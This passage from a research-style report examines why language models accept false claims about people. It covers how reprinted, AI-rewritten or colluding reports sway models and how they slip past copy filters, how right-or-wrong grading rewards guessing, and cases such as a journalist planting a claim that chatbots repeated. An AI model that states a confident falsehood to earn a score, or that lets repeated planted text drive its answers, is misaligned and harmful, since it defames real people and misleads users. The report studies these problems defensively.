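Two extra copies of a report were enough to make Llama 3.2 and phi4 (a Microsoft model) accept most of the false claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted claims from a single report so often that extra copies could hardly raise the rate. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant, since 22 of its answers changed to "true" and 12 changed the other way.

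These figures are counts of accepted claims, so they do not measure how confident the models were. A model that raised its estimate of the probability that each claim was true from 49% to 51% would go from accepting none of the claims to accepting all of them. But the effect persisted when the models could also answer "unsure". With that option, phi4 accepted 33% of the lies after one report and 96% after three copies, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% and 59%.

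In every condition, the models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had no knowledge of those people to check the claims against. A model would also have no knowledge of Ellison if her name had never appeared in its training text. In that case, a widely copied denial would persuade it as readily as a widely copied accusation.

The two smaller models accepted fewer lies again at ten copies. Phi4 accepted 50%, or 61% if answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict are left out. A longer prompt does not explain this drop, because phi4 still accepted 93% of the lies when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Ten identical texts may look suspicious. Consistent with this, phi4 accepted only 55% of the lies when three identical reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News. Llama 3.2 also accepted fewer lies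 when unrelated reports surrounded the three copies, so prompt length may explain part of its decline.

Changing the wording had opposite effects on different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the lies after identical reports and all of them after three differently worded ones. Llama 3.2 accepted fewer when the wording differed. Different wording is weak evidence of independent reporting, since anyone can have a language model rewrite an article. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found that paraphrases of the same evidence can persuade models more than distinct pieces of evidence. Five rewritten versions of one article about Ellison might influence some models more than five exact reprints.

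#### Notes about where the reports came from

A system could tell the model that the reports are copies. In this experiment, a note said that they were all reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The model should then answer as if it had seen one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 mostly ignored the note, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report with no note. It seems to have taken the note as a warning about the story. When it was also allowed to answer "unsure", it did so for every claim, which is a more reasonable response.

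A table listing each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction, worked better on some models. It reduced acceptance to 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49% for Flash and 42% for Llama 3.2, but phi4 stayed at 88%. A false note describing the copies as independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

People could abuse labels that make a model less likely to believe a claim. When Metales and colleagues labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. If a retrieval system wrongly put that label on the two denials in Ellison's case, the model might discard good evidence in her favour.

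A model may also correctly identify that two reports share a source and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* using medical papers, since one clinical trial often leads to several publications. For each of three treatments, GPT-5.5 identified the paper from a separate trial in all ten attempts. In separate prompts that asked it to combine the evidence, it marked a second paper from the original trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts. For two further treatments, an instruction to group the papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. The test was small and the repeated attempts used the same inputs, so the results are better evidence that GPT-5.5's answers are stable than of how common the mistake is.

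### Source preferences, majority and repetition

In the news experiment, more copies usually meant more outlets, so acceptance could rise because the text was repeated or because more sources seemed to agree. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separated these two effects in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about the same invented person, organisation or other subject. The tables disagreed on one detail, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they named a source for each table.

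Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Overall, government sources ranked above newspapers. All the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The sources were invented, so the models were responding to the kind of source and its apparent popularity.

The next tests set a government source against social media users in three ways:

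| How the prompt supported the social media version | Average shift from the original preference | Version the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

Repeating the table reversed the preference in all 13 models, even when no user was added. Adding a second user made little difference unless the table was also repeated. Most of the apparent deference to a majority therefore comes from repeated text, as one would expect if the models partly copy from their context. Repetition even led most models to prefer a version with no source to one with a source.

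Llama 3.2 3B is among the 13 models that favoured a repeated table from one user, yet in the news experiment it accepted none of the 80 lies after three copies from one outlet. These results are hard to reconcile, but the difference between the tasks could matter. Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two versions, so a slight preference for the repeated one could decide the answer, whereas a model judging a single claim could still reject it. If a search finds both accusations and denials about Ellison, the model's task is closer to choosing between versions.

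#### Training a model to ignore repetition

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. They kept a frozen copy of the model, $f_t$, as a teacher and trained the student, $f_s$, to lower

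$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

Here $U$ is a prompt with two tables, and $R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated. The first term keeps the student's answers to $U$ close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to answer $R$ as the teacher would answer $U$.

This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a government source was set against a version with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. Against social media users, the repetition effect fell by 78.3%. The training examples had included only newspapers and private individuals, so the training carried over to new kinds of source. Whether it would carry over to ordinary articles and written answers is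 less clear, because all the tests used tables and multiple choice.

This method fine-tunes the model without a reward. The reweighting formula implies that reinforcement learning could have the same effect only if the reward favoured the true answer more strongly when the prompt repeated the false one.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

Another approach is to filter out copied reports before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which a judge model decided which claims to accept and a small student model trained on the claims it accepted. Each lie arrived in one original report and ten copies. When the system showed the judge only the earliest report from each group of linked copies, the share of lies accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points across four judge models, and the share of true claims accepted fell by 0.5 to 4.2 points.

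Simple counting rules did badly. Accepting every claim with three reports let in all the copied lies but only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring reports from two unlinked groups let in 57% of the lies. The software caught 92% of lightly edited copies, so it had a 57% chance ($1 - 0.92^{10}$) of missing at least one copy in ten, and a single missed copy looked like a second source. An attacker could raise that chance by sending more copies.

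The software also failed to link any of 200 articles to versions that a language model had rewritten. The researchers added a test based on names, dates, figures and quotations, since a rewrite tends to keep them while a second reporter usually finds new ones. The system treated the later article as a copy if more than 60% of these items also appeared in the earlier one. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports.

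The test caught only 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, because journalists normally add their own details. If a local reporter repeats the accusation against Ellison and adds a quotation from a neighbour, the test will probably count the article as a new source.

Finally, the researchers inserted the claims into real news articles and ran both detectors on them. The table shows the share of claims that each judge accepted:

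| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, copies removed | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| False, in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, in AI rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in AI rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

Filtering removed most of the copied lies, but Llama 3.2 also stopped accepting nearly a third of the true claims it would otherwise have accepted, apparently because copies had made it more likely to accept those too. The filter failed completely when two sources agreed on a lie and wrote it up separately, since neither had copied the other.

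The result for reprints is partly circular, because the same software had identified those groups of articles. The design also understated how much filtering can weaken support for true claims. Every copied lie had ten copies, while half the true claims came from a single source and most sources had no copies, so filtering had less support to remove from the true claims. In a real dispute, a news agency may have sent the correction to fifty newspapers, and filtering would then remove much of the correction's support.

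The judge's choice of which claims to accept affected the student more than how often the text repeated them. Without a judge, the student learned 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every report and 83% when it trained only on the first. However, training replayed previously accepted claims, so the student trained repeatedly even on claims that were reported once.

Grouping records wrongly can give a claim too much weight or too little. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) report in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that splitting the same content into more records added 10 to 33 percentage points to its weight in models' decisions, while wrongly merging records removed 9 to 32. Merging Ellison's two denials by mistake could therefore hurt her about as much as failing to merge two copies of the accusation. Bara also found that a filter based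 on similar wording responded strongly to changes in wording but barely to a fourfold change in the number of original sources.

#### Scores that count documents

Copies can also distort the measures developers use to assess answers. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that divides the number of documents contradicting a claim by the number that either support or contradict it. A lower score is better. If the three passages with nothing on record count as irrelevant, the accusation against Ellison scores 2/7 (0.29) and the denial scores 5/7 (0.71). Without the four copies, the accusation scores 0.67 and the denial 0.33.

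The paper uses the score to evaluate answers and to help a model revise them. If a developer instead used the score as a penalty in reinforcement learning, the denial's reward would be 0.33 higher than the accusation's without the copies, but 0.43 lower with them. Training would then push the model towards the accusation only because other websites had copied it.

### Telling the model to count each source once

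Telling a model to count each source once is reasonable when later reports only copy that source, but it would also discount any new information in reports that are partly original.

Shao and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when told to use only the earliest report from each source. In each of 2,976 problems, a model read six reports, three from each of two sources, and estimated the probability that a statement was true. Every report was 65% reliable. They varied the correlation between reports from the same source and stated it in the prompt, along with the other figures needed to calculate the exact answer. They scored each model by the average squared difference between its probability and the correct one.

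Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI were almost exactly right without the instruction to count agreeing reports from one source as one. They followed the instruction almost perfectly, which made their answers worse. When the reports from one source had independent errors, three agreeing reports should have counted as three, but the instruction led the models to count them as one. This raised their squared error by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

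For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, the effect depended on the correlation. The weights in the table are numbers of independent reports, and a positive change means a larger error:

| Correlation within a source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight without the instruction | Change for a model that was already right | Change for Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | +0.0441 | +0.0295 |
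| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | +0.0230 | +0.0066 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | +0.0123 | −0.0095 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0 | −0.0302 |

Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation, so a rule that discounts them could help. But the rule helped more than it hurt only when the correlation was high. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, improved by 0.014 when the errors were independent, although it rarely followed the rule correctly. Its answers had been too close to the starting probability, and the instruction to use the rule happened to move them in the right direction.

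A gentler note was safer. It said that copies add nothing but different reports from one source may still add something, so the model should neither overcount nor undercount them. The note never raised the squared error of the four models by more than 0.0002, but at high correlations it helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did. A developer who knows that the retrieved pages are exact copies could reasonably use the strict rule. The note looks like the better choice for a mixture of reprints and partly original reporting.

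### Newer and older models

The strongest recent models in these studies can discount dependent reports far better than older ones, at least when the prompt supplies the numbers. When three reports were fully correlated and should have counted as one, the older open models Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B counted them as about 3.4 and 5.5, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answer.

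However, a model's release year alone is a poor guide to how it counts repeated reports. Haiku 5.5 is recent but still gave the three reports a weight of 2.9. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, so the comparison mixes the effects of size, training and reasoning. GPT-5.5 used reasoning in the medical test and still counted the same trial twice. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro belong to the same generation but reacted very differently to a single news report. None of these studies followed a model through its training stages, so they cannot show whether reinforcement learning made models better or worse at counting repeated reports.

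Calculating with stated correlations is also easier than judging web pages. Opus and Sol each matched the exact answer in all 998 problems when they were given the exact correlation and two other figures. When Shao and colleagues described the correlation in words and left out the other two figures, Opus matched the exact answer in only 319 problems and Sol in 435. Some of that drop was unavoidable because the models no longer had enough information to calculate the answer. Search results about Ellison would give a model even less information, since web pages rarely state how closely their errors are related.

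## Training a model to say when it does not know

A model that has only conflicting pages about Mara Ellison, or no information about her, can decline to say whether she has a conviction. A base model will usually guess, because in ordinary text a sentence about a person tends to continue with a fact. Post-training teaches most chat models to abstain in some cases. Whether a model abstains depends partly on whether it recognises the name and partly on how its training scored wrong answers compared with "I don't know".

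### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, answers some questions and declines others. They built a more readable copy of parts of the network from units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as a city or a first name. They traced how these features raise or lower one another's activity, then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the same activity in the real model.

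When researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. When they gave it an unfinished sentence containing the same name, without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". In the chat version, a group of features labelled "can't answer" produced the apology. These features seem to be active by default in any conversation with an assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

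When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and it replied "Basketball". Artificially activating the known-answer features in the Batkin conversation made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

Recognising a name can also suppress the refusal when the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and the model refused once the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

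Repetition could therefore harm Ellison even if all the repeated text is true. Fifty articles about a prize she won might make her name familiar enough that the model answers a question about her criminal record instead of declining. Lindsey and colleagues did not vary how often a name appeared in the training text, so they did not show how many articles this would take.

The researchers chose these examples because the method worked on them, and it gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. So the features explain only part of the behaviour. The researchers attribute the default refusal to fine-tuning in general and do not separate reinforcement learning from the other stages.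 They cite Ferrando and colleagues, who had already found features for known and unknown entities with a related technique.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood a model produces, whether fabricated or learned. They blame much of the remaining guesswork on how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever there is any chance of being right.

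Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods. A verifiable reward of 1 or 0 directly creates the same incentive to guess, which is why the reward in the earlier GRPO example discouraged abstention as much as it discouraged the accusation.

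OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the older model higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

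$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9.

Suppose that a model's confidence in the accusation against Ellison matches its share of the training passages, and that the model ignores the three passages with nothing on record. Five accusations and two denials then give a confidence of 5/7, or 0.71. The table shows the average score for making the accusation if this confidence were justified:

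| False passages to denials | Confidence in the accusation | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 2 | 0.71 | +0.43, answers | −0.14, abstains | −1.86, abstains |
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 | +0.80, answers | +0.60, answers | 0, indifferent |

With nine false passages to one denial, the model still outputs the accusation against Ellison at a threshold of 0.75. A higher threshold would prevent this but also suppress many true answers with equal support. If the model had no passages about her and had to invent a crime, a court and a year, no single combination would have much probability, so even a low threshold would favour abstaining. Penalties for errors therefore work better against fabrication than against a falsehood that many pages repeat.

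#### Calibration does not make a claim true

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues report that base models are often well calibrated. They reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards.

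However, calibration is measured over many answers. If 71% of the accusations with this kind of support are true, a model can assign a probability of 0.71 to each of them, be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong about Ellison. It would need information that distinguishes her case from the true ones, such as a court record.

#### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also prove that base models will make some errors even if their training text contains none. The relevant quantity is the singleton rate $s$, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. Alan Turing used a similar count to estimate how much of a population a sample had missed, since many one-off observations suggest that many other cases remain unseen. For arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, the model's error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

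$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, $N$ is the number of training examples and δ measures poor calibration. A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, so the second term is tiny. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in a very large training text, a calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

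For a yes-or-no question, $E$ is 1 and the formula subtracts 2, so it gives no information about whether a model will wrongly state that Ellison has a conviction. It is more relevant to questions about her date of birth, or the name of the court in a trial that never took place. The proof also assumes that the training text is true, in which case repetition helps. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, for example, because so many documents state them. Kalai and colleagues treat false training text as a separate cause of errors and do not analyse it formally. They cite evidence that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters are much more likely to recognise a well-known conspiracy theory as false than a rumour about an accountant.

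### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can adjust to a penalty only if it has information about the penalty. In one of Kalai's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was prompted for Kalai's birthday and instructed to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested more precise instructions on four leading models of the time by adding the scoring rule to each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more often when the rule favoured abstention more strongly, but not often enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

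They also tested a simple check. The model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they are inconsistent. The table shows how this changed the results when the question did not mention the scoring rule:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with a 1-point penalty | Score with penalty and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
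| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every score that included a penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

When a model has learned a falsehood, though, checking for consistency can raise the ratio of false answers to true ones. Suppose the model accuses Ellison with probability 0.5, denies the accusation with probability 0.2 and otherwise abstains. Two independent answers both accuse her 25% of the time and both deny the accusation 4% of the time. The check halves the frequency of accusations, but raises the ratio of accusations to denials from 2.5 to about six. If post-training has already narrowed the model's answers so that 95% accuse her, about 90% of pairs will agree on the accusation and pass the check.

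### Rewards that leave room for abstention

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that training a model with rewards for solving problems made it less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. The paper attributes this to reward functions that do not discourage confident answers when information is missing. Adding artificial mathematics problems that lacked a solution to the training reduced this effect. Such problems are easy to make, because a developer can remove a necessary number from a problem and know that nobody can solve it. Recognising that a problem omits a number is a different skill from recognising that one has no reliable information about a person, so the benefit may not fully carry over to questions about Ellison.

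*TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. During training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the abstention rate quickly fell almost to zero, but it stayed at a meaningful level with the three-level reward. The paper compares the method with others on four sets of knowledge questions, with and without retrieved documents.

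The calculation for Ellison shows what the extra level changes. Take the earlier group of five accusations, two denials and three abstentions, and a grader that knows she has no conviction. The average reward is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.78, which gives these advantages:

| Answer | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| Denial | +2.00 | +1.66 |
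| Abstention | −0.50 | +0.38 |

Training encourages abstention here because more of the answers in the group are false than right. If more were right than false, the average reward would be positive and training would discourage abstention. The change comes when half of the attempted answers are right, which matches the threshold of 0.5 that a 1-point penalty sets in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. The paper's training curves partly fit this, since abstention became rarer on prompts where at least one answer in the group was right.

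The three-level reward also helps when the model never gives the denial. A right-or-wrong reward teaches the model nothing from a group of seven accusations and three abstentions. With the three-level reward, each abstention in that group has an advantage of +1.53 and each accusation has one of −0.65. Training on the group can therefore teach the model to stop accusing her, although it cannot teach the model the truth.

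#### Where the labels come from

All these rewards depend on a correct label. In the reweighting example, with β = 1 and a 3-point penalty for errors, a correct label would cut the probability of the accusation from 0.5 to 0.03 and raise that of the denial to 0.63. If the developer had instead labeled as correct the version that most web pages support, the accusation would count as correct and the denial as an error. The same reward would then raise the probability of the accusation to 0.81 and cut that of the denial to below 0.01. A heavier penalty makes the training more sensitive to the label, whether the label is right or wrong.

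Without a label for Ellison, any benefit depends on the other prompts. If nearly all the frequently repeated claims in those prompts are true, the model may learn to treat repetition as a sign that it can answer correctly, and it may still repeat a popular rumour after abstention training. The training set would need to include widely repeated false claims that someone has checked against the original records and labelled as false. It would also need some true accusations, or the model could learn to reject every accusation. Even then, the model might not be able to tell true accusations from false ones by the text alone, in which case abstaining on both is probably the best it can do.

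### Rewards for an honest level of confidence

Another option is to train the model to give a probability alongside its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the confidence that the model states. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the reward is

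$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

The derivative of the average reward with respect to the stated confidence $q$ is $2(p-q)$, where $p$ is the true probability of being correct. The average reward is therefore highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

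Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score, another standard measure, removes this second incentive. An honest forecast then gets $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is above 0 and below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0, so on hard questions it scores higher than an honest attempt.

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic score and the Brier score on a toy task in which the model had to predict which of several options came next. With the logarithmic score, the model soon chose an invalid option almost every time and stated a confidence of zero, so its calibration error was 0.00 and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier score, it reached an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 0.02. Calibration error is therefore easy to misread when it is reported without accuracy.

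If the training data included a correctly labelled example about Ellison, a model that accused her with a stated confidence of 0.71 would receive a reward of −0.51, and one that stated 0.9 would receive −0.81. Without such an example, RLCR has the same weakness as the abstention rewards, because a rumour with wide support can make the model highly confident.

If a model states its confidence, a product can hide answers below a chosen level, and use a stricter level for accusations of crime than for film trivia, without retraining the model. Displaying the number to users is riskier, because most readers would remember an accusation of fraud even if it came with a confidence figure of 71%. Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding an unreliable answer may be better, since some users disregard warnings of low confidence.

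### What recent measurements count

Published hallucination rates for current models range from 2% to more than 50%, partly because the tests count different things. One of the most widely used tests, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, with answers from academic and industry sources. Models gain points for correct answers and lose them for wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining, and the net score runs from −100 to 100.

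Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

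A model can know more than its competitors and still have a high rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy on the page, and had a net score of 46. The difference of 22 points is the share of questions it answered wrongly. Since it failed on 32% of the questions, its hallucination rate was about 69%. The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose net score was 54:

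| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 45 |

Someone who can check every answer might prefer Fable, because it gives more correct ones. Carbon's pattern looks much safer for questions about whether a person has committed a crime, where one wrong answer can do lasting damage. But the benchmark covers fields such as law, health and software engineering, so it is only indirect evidence about accusations against private people.

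Models have improved on this test. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its accuracy was no lower. GPT-6.2 Astra later had a rate of 59%, but this does not necessarily mean that the rate has risen, because version 1.1 of the test removed questions that had become too easy.

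OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was far lower. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that the model's hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% on the same day. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol had also fallen, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available models' performance. Figures of 2% and 51% can both be accurate for the same model if the questions and denominators differ.

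#### Questions about people

Tests about people are less common. One is FActScore, which checks biographies that a model writes. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart OpenAI published with GPT-5 in 2025, the rates on FActScore ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven of the company's models. No model exceeded 9.6% on either of two other tests, about concepts and objects. Biographies seem unusually difficult, perhaps because they consist largely of dates, places and job titles that a model cannot work out from general knowledge.

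PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, is closer still to the Ellison case. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, repeated from a social media post. These are older models, and a limited search found no PersonQA results for any model released in 2026. OpenAI trained all three with reinforcement learning, but they also differ in size and other ways, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the increase.

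Web access greatly reduced errors in biographies. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows hallucination rates on FActScore between 1.0% and 5.7% for five models. Searching helps when accurate pages about the person are easy to find, but most pages that give a definite answer about Ellison are wrong.

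## False claims about real people: cases and legal outcomes

Chatbots have made false claims about real people since at least 2023, and some of those people have sued. Their cases rarely establish whether the claim came from training text, came from a retrieved page or had no source. A court has to determine what the chatbot wrote, who read it and what the company knew, and it can usually do so without learning why the chatbot wrote it. The best evidence of a cause comes from a journalist who planted a false claim about himself.

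### Claims that someone put online

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain wrote an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a made-up contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, he told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the claim appeared in Gemini, ChatGPT and AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

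Germain invented the claim, so the systems must have taken it from his page or from something that copied it. They almost certainly found it through search, because a day is far too short for a company to train and release a new model. A single page was enough, probably because no other page dealt with the subject. A single page would also be enough for an accusation against Mara Ellison if nobody had written about her before.

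Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published a page that named her the winner of a later contest, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. When Pierre-Louis asked Germain why, he suggested that his claim had more support online, including a few blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to explain that it was false. This is a guess about one attempt, and her page may have failed for other reasons, but it fits the finding of Schuster and colleagues that repeated text can outweigh a better source. If Germain is right, a newspaper that debunks the accusation against Ellison could help keep it in chatbots' answers.

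The best-known case in which repetition in training text may have affected chatbots' answers involves Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. In 2023 he published a disturbing conversation with Sydney, a Microsoft Bing chatbot, and many other outlets wrote about it. For months afterwards, readers sent him screenshots of chatbots that seemed hostile to him. Roose's explanation, quoted in Longreads, is that the models had learned to associate his name with the end of a prominent chatbot. Llama 3 had no connection to Bing, and Meta released it more than a year later, but one version ended a long rant with "I hate Kevin Roose."

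Llama 3's hostility is the strongest evidence for Roose's argument, because the most obvious thing the model shared with the Bing chatbot was text about him. But the user had asked how the model felt about Roose, which invites an opinion, and a fair test would ask the same question about other journalists. The hostility is also an attitude rather than a false statement of fact. Roose described the episode, and his effort to improve his standing with chatbots, in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024). In the article, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, tells him that "chatbots are highly suggestible" and that text a model memorises stays in it.

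### Names attached to the wrong story

ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, as one of the people convicted and imprisoned over a bribery scandal that he had exposed years earlier. Hood complained about this in 2023. His case is one of five that the Taiwanese news outlet 報新聞 checked up to 15 November 2026 for *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026).

The most likely cause is the loose association described earlier, in which accurate articles put a witness's name close to words such as "bribery" and "convicted". The kind of mistake the model made suggests this, but only a search of the training text could rule out a page that had already confused Hood with the people he reported.

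James Keene's case looks similar. Keene is a former prisoner who helped the FBI, and the television series "Black Bird" dramatises his attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer. He alleges in a lawsuit that Google's AI Overviews falsely described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. His name appears alongside another man's alleged murders in the story, so the system may have confused the two men. Google has not confirmed this explanation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene also alleges that Google privately apologised and called the statements an unknown error by its AI platform, and that one overview cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain the claim.

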